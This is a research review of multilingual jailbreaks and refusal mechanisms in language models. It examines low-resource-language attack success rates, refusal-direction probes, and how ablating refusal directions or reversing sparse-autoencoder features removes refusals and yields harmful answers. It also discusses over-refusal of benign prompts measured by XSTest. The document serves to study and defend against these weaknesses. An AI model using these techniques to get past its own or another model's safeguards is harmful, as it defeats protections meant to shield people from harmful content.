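In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated 520 harmful English instructions into 12 languages and labelled GPT-4's replies by hand. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to under 1% of the instructions in English, 43% in Scots Gaelic and 53% in Zulu. The paper's headline figure of 79% is higher because it counts an instruction as answered if GPT-4 gave a harmful reply in any of four low-resource languages (Scots Gaelic, Zulu, Hmong and Guarani). In Hmong and Guarani, about two thirds of the replies were unclear. GPT-4 often just named the language, translated the request into English or wrote nonsense.

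Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, had native speakers translate 315 harmful prompts into nine languages, so poor machine translation can't explain their results. They called a language high-resource if it makes up over 1% of Common Crawl and low-resource if less than 0.1%. ChatGPT gave unsafe replies to 0.6% of the prompts in English, 4.3% in the high-resource languages and 14.9% in the low-resource ones (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). GPT-4's rates were 1.0%, 3.6% and 10.2%. These rates are far below those for Zulu and Scots Gaelic, but they also rise as training text becomes scarcer.

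### Tests of newer models

Simply translating a harmful prompt now seems to work much less well on commercial models. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested seven of them in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. With single translated prompts, only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies more than 10% of the time, at 17% in Zulu and 13% in Swahili. Longer conversations produced far more harmful answers, but they did so in English too, so that weakness isn't specific to low-resource languages.

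This is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Marx and Dunaiski tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and used only 47 single prompts, so DeepSeek's 17% amounts to about eight replies. They also kept only the prompts that Google Translate handled best.

The improvement since 2023 is also smaller than they suggest. They compare their results with an 83.49% rate of harmful replies in Swahili, which they attribute to Deng and colleagues. But Deng and colleagues reported an average rate of 14.9% across three low-resource languages, with Bengali at 28.3%, so the rate for Swahili was at most 16.5%. The 83.49% figure is closer to the 80.9% average that Deng and colleagues found for ChatGPT when they combined the translated prompts with a known English jailbreak instruction.

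*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) covers ten models in seven languages, including the newer Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The models could call tools. When they answered harmful requests without calling one, only 2.0% of the replies were harmful overall, but the rate for Gemma 4 31B in Igbo was 24.5%. Qwen 3.5 27B gave no harmful replies without a tool call, though it did produce harmful content after calling a tool. The replies in Lao and Haitian Creole showed that a low rate of harm can mean either that a model refuses or that it can't understand the request or answer in that language.

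Two other benchmarks compare refusal in English with refusal in African languages. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) covers Somali in open-weight models. *LSR* (2026) covers West African languages and describes the loss of refusal in them as severe enough to matter in practice. So the gap persists in at least some current models, but its size in the leading proprietary ones is uncertain.

### The gap in models that researchers can inspect

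To find a cause, researchers need access to activations, so they have mostly studied open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Aziz and colleagues measured refusal in 23 languages, which they grouped by the same Common Crawl thresholds as Deng and colleagues. Averaged over three such models, refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Each cell below gives the percentages of harmful and harmless requests refused, in that order.

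| Language | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5 / 0.4 | 97.9 / 2.0 | 92.7 / 0.4 |
| High-resource average (10) | 85.6 / 0.9 | 94.5 / 1.7 | 83.5 / 0.6 |
| Medium-resource average (7) | 74.4 / 2.5 | 92.5 / 1.6 | 69.8 / 1.1 |
| Swahili | 22.9 / 9.0 | 86.2 / 1.0 | 38.6 / 0.8 |
| Amharic | 4.4 / 5.4 | 72.7 / 14.4 | 9.8 / 7.0 |
| Burmese | 29.5 / 8.4 | 54.9 / 3.8 | 40.2 / 8.0 |
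| Khmer | 31.1 / 7.0 | 74.3 / 5.4 | 44.8 / 5.2 |
| Sinhala | 41.4 / 11.6 | 67.0 / 5.8 | 40.9 / 4.8 |
| Yoruba | 43.5 / 39.8 | 66.6 / 30.4 | 20.8 / 9.8 |

For most combinations of model and language, the model still refuses harmful requests much more often than harmless ones. Qwen is an exception in Amharic and Yoruba, where it refuses both at nearly the same rate, so those refusals have little to do with harm. Some may be replies in which Qwen failed to understand the request, and some are probably labelling errors. Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label refusals. When they checked 600 replies in low-resource languages by hand, they found that it had labelled 32 of the 473 non-refusals (about 7%) as refusals.

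The choice of judge affects measured refusal rates more widely. Wang and colleagues tested the same three models on the same benchmark, but translated the replies into English before classifying them. Their compliance rates imply that Gemma refuses 43% of harmful requests in Yoruba, against 67% in the table. For Llama in Korean, their refusal rate is higher, at 71% against 51% in the study by Aziz and colleagues. Both studies show a large gap between English and the low-resource languages, but a difference of 10 or 20 points between the studies may come from the judging rather than the models.

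There are two main explanations for why models refuse fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages. The model's activations may carry little or no information that the request is harmful, or they may carry that information without it leading to a refusal. The model's responses look the same in both cases, but the first requires the model to learn more about harm in that language, while the second might only require adjusting how the model uses the information it already represents.

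A third possibility is that the model understands too little of the request to give any useful answer, harmful or not. Aziz and colleagues report scores on Global-MMLU, a translated exam with four options per question, for four of the six low-resource languages. Qwen scores 26% to 28% and Gemma 23% to 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. These scores are probably lower than the models' understanding warrants, because of the exam's format or the way the researchers ran it. Gemma scores only 29% in Swahili but refuses 86% of harmful Swahili requests and 1% of harmless ones, so it must understand some Swahili.

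### Overlapping clusters

Wang and colleagues favour the explanation that models don't clearly recognise these requests as harmful. They plotted activations in two dimensions, at the layer where they had extracted the refusal direction. In English, harmful and harmless requests formed clearly separate clusters, but in other languages the clusters were closer together, especially in Llama. The harmful requests that the model had answered lay between the clusters. They concluded that languages share the refusal direction, but that in many languages it doesn't clearly separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

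Their measurements support only part of this. They used the silhouette score, the same measure of cluster separation that Ivanova used:

| Model | English | German | Thai | Chinese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

English always has the highest silhouette score, but among the other languages the scores don't predict refusal. In Llama, Yoruba has a better score than German, yet the model answers 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German. Qwen shows the same reversal, and Yoruba has the lowest score only in Gemma. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact cluster that is still poorly separated from the harmless one. If so, the silhouette score is a poor measure of the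 separation that matters for refusal.

This is generally to be expected, because the silhouette score depends on distances across every coordinate, and most coordinates have nothing to do with harm. Suppose activations have 1,000 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each cluster, and harmful and harmless requests differ by 10 in just one of them. Two points in the same cluster are typically √2000 ≈ 44.7 apart, and two points in different clusters √2100 ≈ 45.8 apart. The silhouette score is then only about 0.02, even though that one coordinate separates the clusters perfectly.

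A failure of action would also explain why the answered requests lie between the clusters. Most of the answered harmful requests in the earlier two-coordinate example lie there too. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers need to measure separation along a particular direction and compare it with refusal in the same language.

### How much of the English direction remains

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (August 2026), Oppong, Sahil and colleagues measured how far harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili move a model's activations along the English direction. They translated questions from Do-Not-Answer, a set of prompts that a model should refuse. Native speakers corrected the translations and wrote a second version of each question, adapted to local idiom and culture. For each language, the researchers took the difference between the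 mean activations for harmful and safe prompts at layer 16 and the last input token.

Their main measure is the retained share, the cosine times the ratio of the lengths. They compute it from the English difference vector r_en and the vector r_ℓ for language ℓ:

retained share = (r_enᵀ r_ℓ) / (r_enᵀ r_en)

The two forms are equal because the numerator is ‖r_en‖ ‖r_ℓ‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the vectors, and the denominator is ‖r_en‖². The share can therefore be low because r_ℓ points in a different direction from r_en, because it is short relative to r_en, or both.

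The shares for the literal translations were:

| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

All except Swahili in Llama are below 10%, and half are negative. A negative value means that harmful prompts in that language score lower along the English direction than the safe ones do. The culturally adapted prompts gave similar results, including 27.7% for Swahili in Llama.

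Dividing each share by its cosine shows that the vectors are about 0.28 to 0.60 times as long as the English one. The low shares are mainly due to the low cosines, which are between −0.15 and 0.14, apart from 0.46 for Swahili in Llama. With a cosine of 0.9, like the one Kompella and Mahajan found between English and Indian languages, the same lengths would give shares of 25% to 54%.

The choice of safe prompts could explain these low cosines. The English safe prompts come from a prompt-safety dataset, the Twi ones from parallel English and Twi text, and the rest from general instruction data. Each difference vector therefore reflects both harm and whatever else distinguishes Do-Not-Answer questions from that language's safe text, such as topic or length.

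Suppose, for example, that harm adds 1 unit to the first coordinate in both languages. The English datasets also differ by 3 units in the second coordinate, and the Swahili datasets by 3 units in the third. The difference vectors are then (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3). Their cosine is 0.1 and the retained share is 10%, even though the model represents harm identically in both languages.

The same problem affects another finding by Oppong and colleagues. Within each language, the vectors for literal and culturally adapted prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more. Oppong and colleagues take this as evidence that the models encode the same concepts in both versions. But they computed both vectors by subtracting the same average for safe prompts. If the difference between datasets makes up most of each vector, the cosine will be close to 1 whether or not the model represents the meaning of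 either version.

Oppong and colleagues also estimated the probability that the models would begin a reply with one of a list of standard refusals, which averaged about 1%. This estimate misses refusals that were worded differently or written in an unexpected language, and the models often switched languages. For instance, when asked a harmful question in Twi, Qwen replied in French that the question seemed to be in Wolof.

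They argue that the models understand the requests but don't connect them to the safety mechanism learned in English. Their example is Mistral complying with a harmful request in fluent Swahili, but they write in their notes on the same example that Mistral failed to understand the literal version and only partly understood the adapted one. They also describe their evidence as correlational. They didn't add or remove the English direction in any of these languages, so their results concern geometry and don't show whether the direction would still affect refusal. Other studies found that it does. For example, ablating the English direction removed most of the remaining refusals in Bashkir and Tajik.

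### Harmful requests that score high but get an answer

Aziz and colleagues tested whether the information needed for refusal is present when refusal fails. They scored translated prompts from all 23 languages along their pooled high-resource direction, using the layer where removing that direction reduced refusal most (layer 15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma and 10 in Llama). The AUROC for separating harmful from harmless requests was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance in the weakest. In several combinations of model and language, the direction separated the two well even though the model refused fewer than half of the harmful requests.

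In low-resource languages, harmful requests scored lower on average than in high-resource ones, though still above harmless requests, so fewer of them reached the range in which the model refuses. A threshold set on high-resource languages therefore classified low-resource prompts poorly, especially in Qwen and Llama. Resetting the threshold with only one or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless requests often improved the classification, as we would expect if the main problem were a shift in the scores.

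If low scores cause the missing refusals, raising the scores should make the model refuse. Aziz and colleagues added the direction to Qwen's activations at increasing strengths. Refusal of harmful requests rose in every tier, and lower-resource languages needed more of the direction before refusal peaked. However, some harmful requests went unrefused at any strength. The comparison covers only harmful requests, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the model would start to refuse at the strengths low-resource languages need.

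A simple downward shift in scores doesn't explain all the results in low-resource languages. With a fixed threshold, lower scores should make the model refuse fewer harmless requests too, but it refused almost 10% of them on average in low-resource languages, compared with about 1% in high-resource ones. Mislabelled replies could account for much of that difference. The rest suggests that the scores are noisier in low-resource languages, or that some refusals have a different cause, such as a failure to understand the request.

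If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, the best threshold at an AUROC of 0.85 would still misclassify about 23% of harmful requests and 23% of harmless ones. The error rate falls to 12% at 0.95 and 5% at 0.99. So even on this evidence, a failure to recognize harmful requests may explain part of the gap in the languages with weaker separation.

### Benign requests worded like harmful ones

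The AUROC also depends on the harmless prompts used for comparison. Aziz and colleagues used everyday instructions from Alpaca, which differ from harmful requests in topic and wording. These are *easy negatives*, because a classifier could separate them from harmful requests by detecting words about weapons or hacking, without representing harm. *Hard negatives* are benign requests that resemble harmful ones.

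Surface wording can cause refusal even in English. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest*, a standard source of hard negatives, to find models that refuse too much. They wrote 250 safe prompts that use alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and changed them as little as possible to create 200 unsafe counterparts, such as one about killing a person. One version of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts, which they attribute to excessive sensitivity to particular words.

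In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) compared the two kinds of negatives in English and nine other languages. They trained probes on English activations at the last prompt token and applied them unchanged to translated prompts. In the easy condition, the probe had to separate AdvBench instructions from Alpaca ones. In the hard condition, it had to separate the two halves of XSTest. The table gives the AUROC for each condition, along with chrF, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches the original English when translated back.

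| Language | chrF | Qwen 2.5 7B, easy | Qwen 2.5 7B, hard | Aya Expanse 8B, easy | Aya Expanse 8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Spanish | 76.6 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | 62.4 | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | 67.6 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | 67.7 | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 72.0 | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
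| Telugu | 68.6 | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 61.9 | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 55.5 | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

With easy negatives, the probe reproduces the high AUROCs that Aziz and colleagues found. With hard negatives, it still works well in high- and medium-resource languages, but does much worse in Telugu and Swahili and is close to chance in Amharic. Balani and Panda conclude that the model's representation of harm itself degrades in low-resource languages, and that easy negatives had hidden this.

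Their paper misdescribes the 200 harmful prompts in XSTest as "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones", when they are the unsafe counterparts to those requests. The mistake seems to be confined to the description, because the numbers of prompts match the original dataset and a probe could hardly reach 0.997 in English if both halves were safe.

The harmful prompts differ between the conditions, which matters for the conclusion. Balani and Panda state that the conditions differ only in how closely surface form corresponds to meaning, but AdvBench consists of instructions and XSTest of single-sentence questions, in which one mistranslated word can reverse the meaning.

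The probes also come from different layers. In each condition, Balani and Panda chose the layer with the highest English AUROC. For easy and hard negatives respectively, these were layers 13 and 23 of 28 in Qwen, and layers 3 and 20 in Aya. Late layers may transfer less well between languages for reasons unrelated to harm. In Sarvam-30B, for example, information about the language of the text is weakest in the middle layers and grows stronger again in later ones. Measuring the AUROC for hard negatives at layer 13 in Qwen would show how much of the drop comes from the change of layer. It would also allow a fairer comparison with Aziz and colleagues, who read Qwen at layer 15, though with a different direction.

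### Translation quality and tokenizers

The drop might also come from the translations, which Balani and Panda produced with a fairly small, 600-million-parameter model. They found larger drops in languages with lower translation quality scores (chrF), but this correlation depended mostly on Amharic and was not significant without it. A better test is to compare languages with similar chrF scores. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all score about 68, yet Qwen's AUROC drops by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese.

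However, chrF may miss the errors that matter most for XSTest. Fifty of the 250 safe prompts depend on English homonyms or figures of speech, like "kill time". A model that translates "kill time" word for word can turn a safe prompt into a question about actual killing. If the same model then translates the result back word for word, the English idiom reappears and the prompt gets a high chrF score.

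Errors of this kind can't explain the whole drop. If all 50 of these prompts became indistinguishable from harmful ones and the probe separated the rest perfectly, the AUROC would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, well above the 0.786 for Swahili. Mistranslations elsewhere in the dataset could lower the AUROC further, so the best check would be to test the probe on prompts that native speakers have written or corrected.

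Tokenizers are another possible cause. A model's tokenizer tends to split text into smaller pieces when the language was rare in its training data. Balani and Panda measured *fertility*, the number of tokens in each translation per word of the English original. In Qwen it ranges from 1.1 for Mandarin to 8.2 for Telugu. Spreading a request over more tokens could weaken the information about harm that reaches the final token. Higher fertility went with larger drops in AUROC in both models, although the correlation was significant only in Aya. Hindi doesn't fit the pattern. In Qwen its fertility is slightly higher than Amharic's (5.3 against 5.2), but its AUROC drops by only 0.069, compared with 0.416 for Amharic.

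Balani and Panda used partial correlations to test whether resource tier still predicts the drop when other factors are held fixed. With chrF held fixed, the correlation with tier was about 0.7 in both models (reported p = 0.038 in Qwen and 0.032 in Aya). With both chrF and fertility held fixed, the correlation fell to 0.28 in Qwen and 0.42 in Aya, and neither was significant. Fertility wasn't significant either when they controlled for chrF and tier.

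Even the first result is weaker than reported. Its p-values match seven degrees of freedom, which is right for a plain correlation across nine languages, but holding one variable fixed leaves only six. With six, the p-values are about 0.056 and 0.049. The data show large drops in three low-resource languages, but nine languages are too few to separate such closely related factors and identify the cause.

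### High AUROC and near-zero retention

The results of Aziz and colleagues are hard to reconcile with those of Oppong and colleagues. The retained share is the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts along the English direction, divided by the same gap in English. The AUROC also depends on that gap. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and their averages are g apart, then AUROC = Φ(g / (σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

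Suppose that in English the gap is four standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.998, and that scores are equally spread out in the other language. Different retained shares would then give:

| Retained share | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.998 |
| 50% | 0.92 |
| 27% | 0.78 |
| 10% | 0.61 |
| 0% | 0.50 |
| −7% | 0.42 |

If the scores are as spread out as in English, an AUROC of 0.85 requires a retained share of about 37%. A share of 10% could produce the same AUROC only if the scores were about a quarter as spread out. If the share is negative, the AUROC stays below 0.5 however small the spread is, at least for normal distributions. Yet for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in both Swahili and Amharic, Oppong and colleagues found shares of about −1%, while Aziz and colleagues found AUROCs far above chance.

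The studies differ in several ways, and some of these are unlikely to be the reason:

| | Aziz and colleagues | Oppong and colleagues | Balani and Panda, easy condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the direction or probe | ten high-resource languages | English | English |
| Layer in Qwen | 15 | 16 | 13 |
| Harmful prompts | translated from one English set | translated from one English set, corrected by native speakers | translated from one English set |
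| Harmless prompts | translated from one English set | a different dataset for English and most other languages | translated from one English set |
| Result for Swahili in Qwen | AUROC far above chance | retained share of −1.1% | AUROC of 0.991 |

All three groups used the same released model, though Balani and Panda ran it at reduced numerical precision. The choice of layer is an unlikely cause in Qwen, because the layers read, 15 and 16, are adjacent. It could matter more in Llama, where Aziz and colleagues read layer 10 and Oppong and colleagues read layer 16. Using English as the only source language is also an unlikely cause, since Balani and Panda did the same and found an AUROC of 0.991 in Swahili.

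That leaves the prompts as the most likely reason. Prompts translated from one English set keep the same incidental differences between harmful and safe prompts in every language, which helps an English direction separate the two and raises the AUROC. When the safe prompts come from unrelated datasets, these differences vary by language and lower the retained share towards zero. So translated prompts probably overstate how well the representation of harm transfers, and safe prompts from unrelated datasets probably understate it.

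Computing the retained share and the AUROC on the same prompts would test this explanation. Oppong and colleagues could translate their English safe prompts into the four African languages and recompute the shares. If the shares stayed near zero, the conflict would need another explanation.

### What the models recognise

Aziz and colleagues showed that information correlated with harm is present in low-resource languages even when refusal fails. This rules out a complete failure of recognition, at least for blatantly harmful requests. But the information may not be about harm itself, because differences in topic and wording could also produce a high AUROC when the harmless prompts are easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. They also tested their classifiers on two other safety benchmarks, including MultiJail, and the best one for Gemma reached balanced accuracies above 90% on both. However,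 neither benchmark included harmless prompts, so they reused the ones derived from Alpaca.

When adding the refusal direction restores refusal in a low-resource language, the later steps leading to refusal must still work in that language. But the model may not have recognised the request as harmful beforehand, because adding the direction makes models refuse harmless requests too.

The evidence fits a mixture of the two failures. Qwen's activations separate blatantly harmful requests in Swahili from ordinary ones almost perfectly, yet the model refuses only 23% of the harmful ones. This points to a failure of action. The separation is much weaker when the distinction depends on a sentence's precise meaning, which points to a failure of recognition. However, the change of layer and the translations may make the separation look weaker than it is.

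This limits what a better threshold could achieve. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.991 allows a threshold that catches 90% of harmful Swahili requests while flagging about 2% of ordinary ones. The Swahili AUROC is only 0.786 when the harmless requests are XSTest's benign prompts, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. Catching 90% of harmful requests would then mean refusing about 56% of the benign prompts in Swahili and about 86% in Amharic.

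## From base model to chat model

All the experiments across languages used chat models, so they don't show where the refusal direction comes from. Safety training might create it or strengthen something already present from pre-training. Chat training starts from the base model's weights, so the two models use roughly the same coordinates, and a direction found in one can be used in the other without first mapping between their activations. Researchers can test a chat model's direction in the base model (backward transfer) or a base model's direction in the chat model (forward transfer). Backward transfer has worked better so far, though few models have been tested both ways.

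### Chat directions in base models

Arditi and colleagues ran harmful and harmless instructions through four chat models and the base models behind them. For each instruction, they measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the chat model's refusal direction. In both the base and chat models, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. They concluded that the direction already exists after pre-training and that safety training uses it for refusal.

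This shows that the direction is readable in base models, but it's better evidence about harmfulness than about refusal. The base models received only the instruction and a line break, with no markers for a user or an assistant. Text like that isn't especially likely to continue with a refusal, so the direction was probably picking up the content of the request. Since the harmless instructions came from Alpaca, it could even be separating the instructions by topic rather than by harmfulness.

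Kissane and colleagues (2024) tested whether the refusal direction has a causal effect in base models. They gave three base models 100 harmful requests, each formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and counted replies that opened with a stock refusal. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and the matching chat models refused 90%. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) later built on this work in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, where they tested forward transfer.

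They then extracted directions from 32 pairs of instructions. Adding a refusal direction made the base models refuse over 88% of harmful requests. It also caused refusals of harmless requests. In the Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B base models, ablating the direction removed nearly all refusals. For these two models, chat training seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism.

The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, behaved differently. Adding a direction still induced refusals in the base model, but ablation did not remove them. In Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA 1, ablating the chat direction removed refusals, but ablating the base direction did not. Vicuna's refusals included long moral explanations, while the base model's were blunt. Adding the base model's own direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals", in which the model says it doesn't understand or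 can't help.

### Refusals in the pre-training data

One objection is that these base models may have learned refusal from chat assistants. Qwen 2's developers report that its pre-training data included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models, and the same may be true of Qwen 1.5. Google filtered Gemma 2's pre-training data to reduce unsafe text. Web text collected after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 may also contain its refusals. So in the two models where backward transfer works best, pre-training may already have taught some of what chat training normally teaches.

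LLaMA 1 is the best evidence against this objection, because its web data predates ChatGPT and it still refused about half of the harmful requests. A further check used Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public dataset called the Pile. It refused only 13% of harmful requests in a plain conversation format, but 100% after a short preamble that described a helpful and polite AI assistant. Many of these were incompetent refusals, which a model could pick up from ordinary text because people often write that they are sorry but can't help.

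The Pythia result also shows that a base model's refusal rate means little on its own. A base model predicts how the text will continue, so it is more likely to refuse a harmful request when the prompt describes a polite assistant than when it describes a villain. The 48% figure would therefore change with the wording of the prompt.

Text from chat assistants in the pre-training data could still explain why ablation works in some base models. Ablation worked in the two models whose pre-training data is most in doubt and failed in LLaMA 1, whose data is clean. With only three models, this could easily be a coincidence, or it could be because LLaMA 1 is weaker than Gemma 2. Even so, there is much stronger evidence that ordinary human text teaches a model to represent harmful content than that it produces the same refusal mechanism as chat training.

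### Base directions in chat models

Du and colleagues tested forward transfer in the Llama 3.1 8B family. They compared the base model, Meta's chat model, and a model that had received only *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example conversations. They extracted a direction from each model using Arditi and colleagues' method. The table shows the share of 100 test prompts that each model refused.

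| Model tested | Source of direction | Harmful requests refused, after ablation | Harmless requests refused, after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | no intervention | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Base | base | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| SFT | no intervention | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| SFT | SFT | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SFT | base | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Chat | no intervention | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Chat | chat | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Chat | SFT | 0.36 | 0.98 |
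| Chat | base | 0.95 | 0.08 |

Ablating the chat model's own refusal direction almost eliminates its refusals, while ablating the base model's direction leaves nearly all of them in place. The base direction also has a very low cosine similarity with the other two directions. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that forward transfer is limited.

However, the base direction hardly works in the base model either. Ablating it there lowers refusals only from 21 to 17 in 100, so its failure in the chat model may have little to do with transfer. Similarly, when the SFT model's own direction is ablated, it still refuses 79% of harmful requests, so it would be surprising if a direction from another model did better. Oddly, the SFT direction removes far more refusals in the chat model than in the SFT model, which suggests that the SFT model has other ways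 of producing refusals.

Adding the base direction makes the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests but the chat model only 8%. Du and colleagues suggest that preference training, a later stage in which a model learns from comparisons between answers, made the chat model less likely to refuse. But the SFT model is a Tülu 3 model, which a different group of researchers trained from the same base model using their own data. Because it isn't an earlier checkpoint of the chat model, the two could differ for many reasons besides preference training.

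Two teams trained the same base model separately, but the SFT direction still removed most of the chat model's refusals. The shared part could come from the base model or from similar examples of refusal in the two training sets.

The results for two other families are less uniform than the paper's conclusion:

| Chat model | Direction | Harmful requests refused, after ablation | Harmless requests refused, after addition |
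|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | no intervention | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | chat | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | base | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 2 9B | no intervention | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 9B | chat | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | base | 0.87 | 0.09 |

In Qwen, the base model's direction removes about 85% of the chat model's refusals, nearly as many as the chat model's own direction does. Du and colleagues describe forward transfer, from base to chat, as unsuccessful in both Qwen and Gemma, but that is a fair description only of Gemma.

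### The contrast with truthfulness

Directions for truthfulness transferred well from base model to chat model. Du and colleagues subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, and the resulting directions were very similar in all three Llama models. A probe trained on the base model classified statements in the chat model about as accurately as a probe trained on the chat model itself. Their accuracies differed by at most four percentage points across six datasets.

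Steering led to the same conclusion. Each model was asked whether a statement was true, while the direction was added or subtracted to try to flip its answer. The effect was measured as the change in the gap between the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE", as a share of the largest change possible. Ivanova used a similar measure for compliance.

In the chat model, the base direction had effects between 0.66 and 0.90, all within 0.04 of the chat direction's. Du and colleagues didn't report testing backward transfer for truthfulness, but it would probably work too because the directions are so similar.

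The comparison is somewhat biased against refusal. Base and chat models can both label statements as true or false, so the researchers could use the same layer and text format for each. The formats differed for refusal, and the Llama base model refused only a fifth of the harmful requests. The contrast may therefore reflect both how well each direction could be measured and what chat training changes.

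### Why transfer might work in only one direction

The findings on refusal can all be true, because they concern different properties and different directions of transfer. Arditi and colleagues measured how readable the chat direction is in base models. Kissane and colleagues mainly tested its causal effect there, and Du and colleagues tested the causal effect of base directions in chat models. They also used different models:

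| Model family | Chat direction in the base model | Base direction in the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | addition and ablation work | ablation works, addition is weak |
| Gemma 2 9B | addition and ablation work | little effect |
| LLaMA 1 7B | addition works, ablation fails | ablation fails |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not tested | little effect |

Gemma is the only clear case where a direction transfers from the chat model to the base model but not the other way. Low cosine similarity between the two models' directions can't explain this by itself, because cosine similarity is symmetric. The difference has to come from how strongly each model refuses or from how well researchers can estimate each direction.

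A difference in refusal strength could be enough to explain why ablating the same vector stops refusals in the base model but not in the chat model. A rough match between directions may remove hesitant refusals but not firm ones, as the Tajik direction did in Belarusian and English. Suppose both models refuse when a request's score, meaning the activation's component along some shared direction, is at least 2. A harmful request typically scores 2.5 in the base model and 6 in the chat model. If the ablated vector has a cosine of 0.6 with the shared direction, ablation leaves 64% of each score. The base model's score falls to 1.6 and it answers, while the chat model's score falls to 3.8 and it still refuses.

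Another hypothesis, as for Bashkir and Tajik, is that a model which seldom refuses gives a poor estimate of its refusal direction. Let h be the average change in activations due to harmful content, and s the further change when the model refuses. If the model refuses a share p of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones, the difference in means is:

r = h + p s

The vector contains nearly all of s when p = 0.98, as in the Llama chat model, but only about a fifth of s when p = 0.21, as in the base model, where it is mostly about harm. Ablating the base model's vector would do little to refusal in any model, which fits the drop in refusal from 0.21 to 0.17 in the base model.

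This can't be the whole explanation for Llama. If h and s are perpendicular and the same in both models, the cosine between the two difference vectors is at least 0.76, whatever the lengths of h and s. Du and colleagues found a very low cosine, so something else must have differed. One candidate is the token position, because they took the chat direction from the last token of the prompt and the base direction from the fourth-last. In the base model's short template, the fourth-last token is at or near the end of the request, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect harmfulness more than refusal.

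Gemma is harder to explain this way, since both of its directions came from the same layer and the last token. Kissane and colleagues also found that many of the Gemma base model's refusals resembled those of a chat model. Extracting a base direction under a preamble like the one that made Pythia refuse everything would test the hypothesis. If that direction worked in the chat model, the earlier failures would be due to poor estimates. If it still failed, chat training has probably changed the mechanism.

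### Features learned from base models

*Sparse autoencoders* offer a comparison that doesn't depend on how often the base model refuses. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of vectors, called *features*, and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them:

x ≈ b + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

Here the v's are the features, the a's are their strengths (mostly zero), and b is a constant vector. If a dictionary learned from a base model can rebuild a chat model's activations, then the chat model mostly uses features the base model already had.

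In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used public dictionaries trained on base models to study the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each harmful request, they took the features closest to the refusal direction and picked the 20 with the largest estimated effect on refusal. Reversing the sign of these features in the chat models reduced refusal and led to harmful answers. So features learned from a base model's activations can influence refusal after chat training.

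They also trained Gemma's dictionary further on real chat conversations, at five layers, and compared how well the two versions rebuild the chat model's refusal direction. The cosine between the rebuilt and original directions was 0.86 with the base dictionary and 0.98 with the chat dictionary, so the base dictionary captures about 74% of the direction's squared length and the chat dictionary about 96%.

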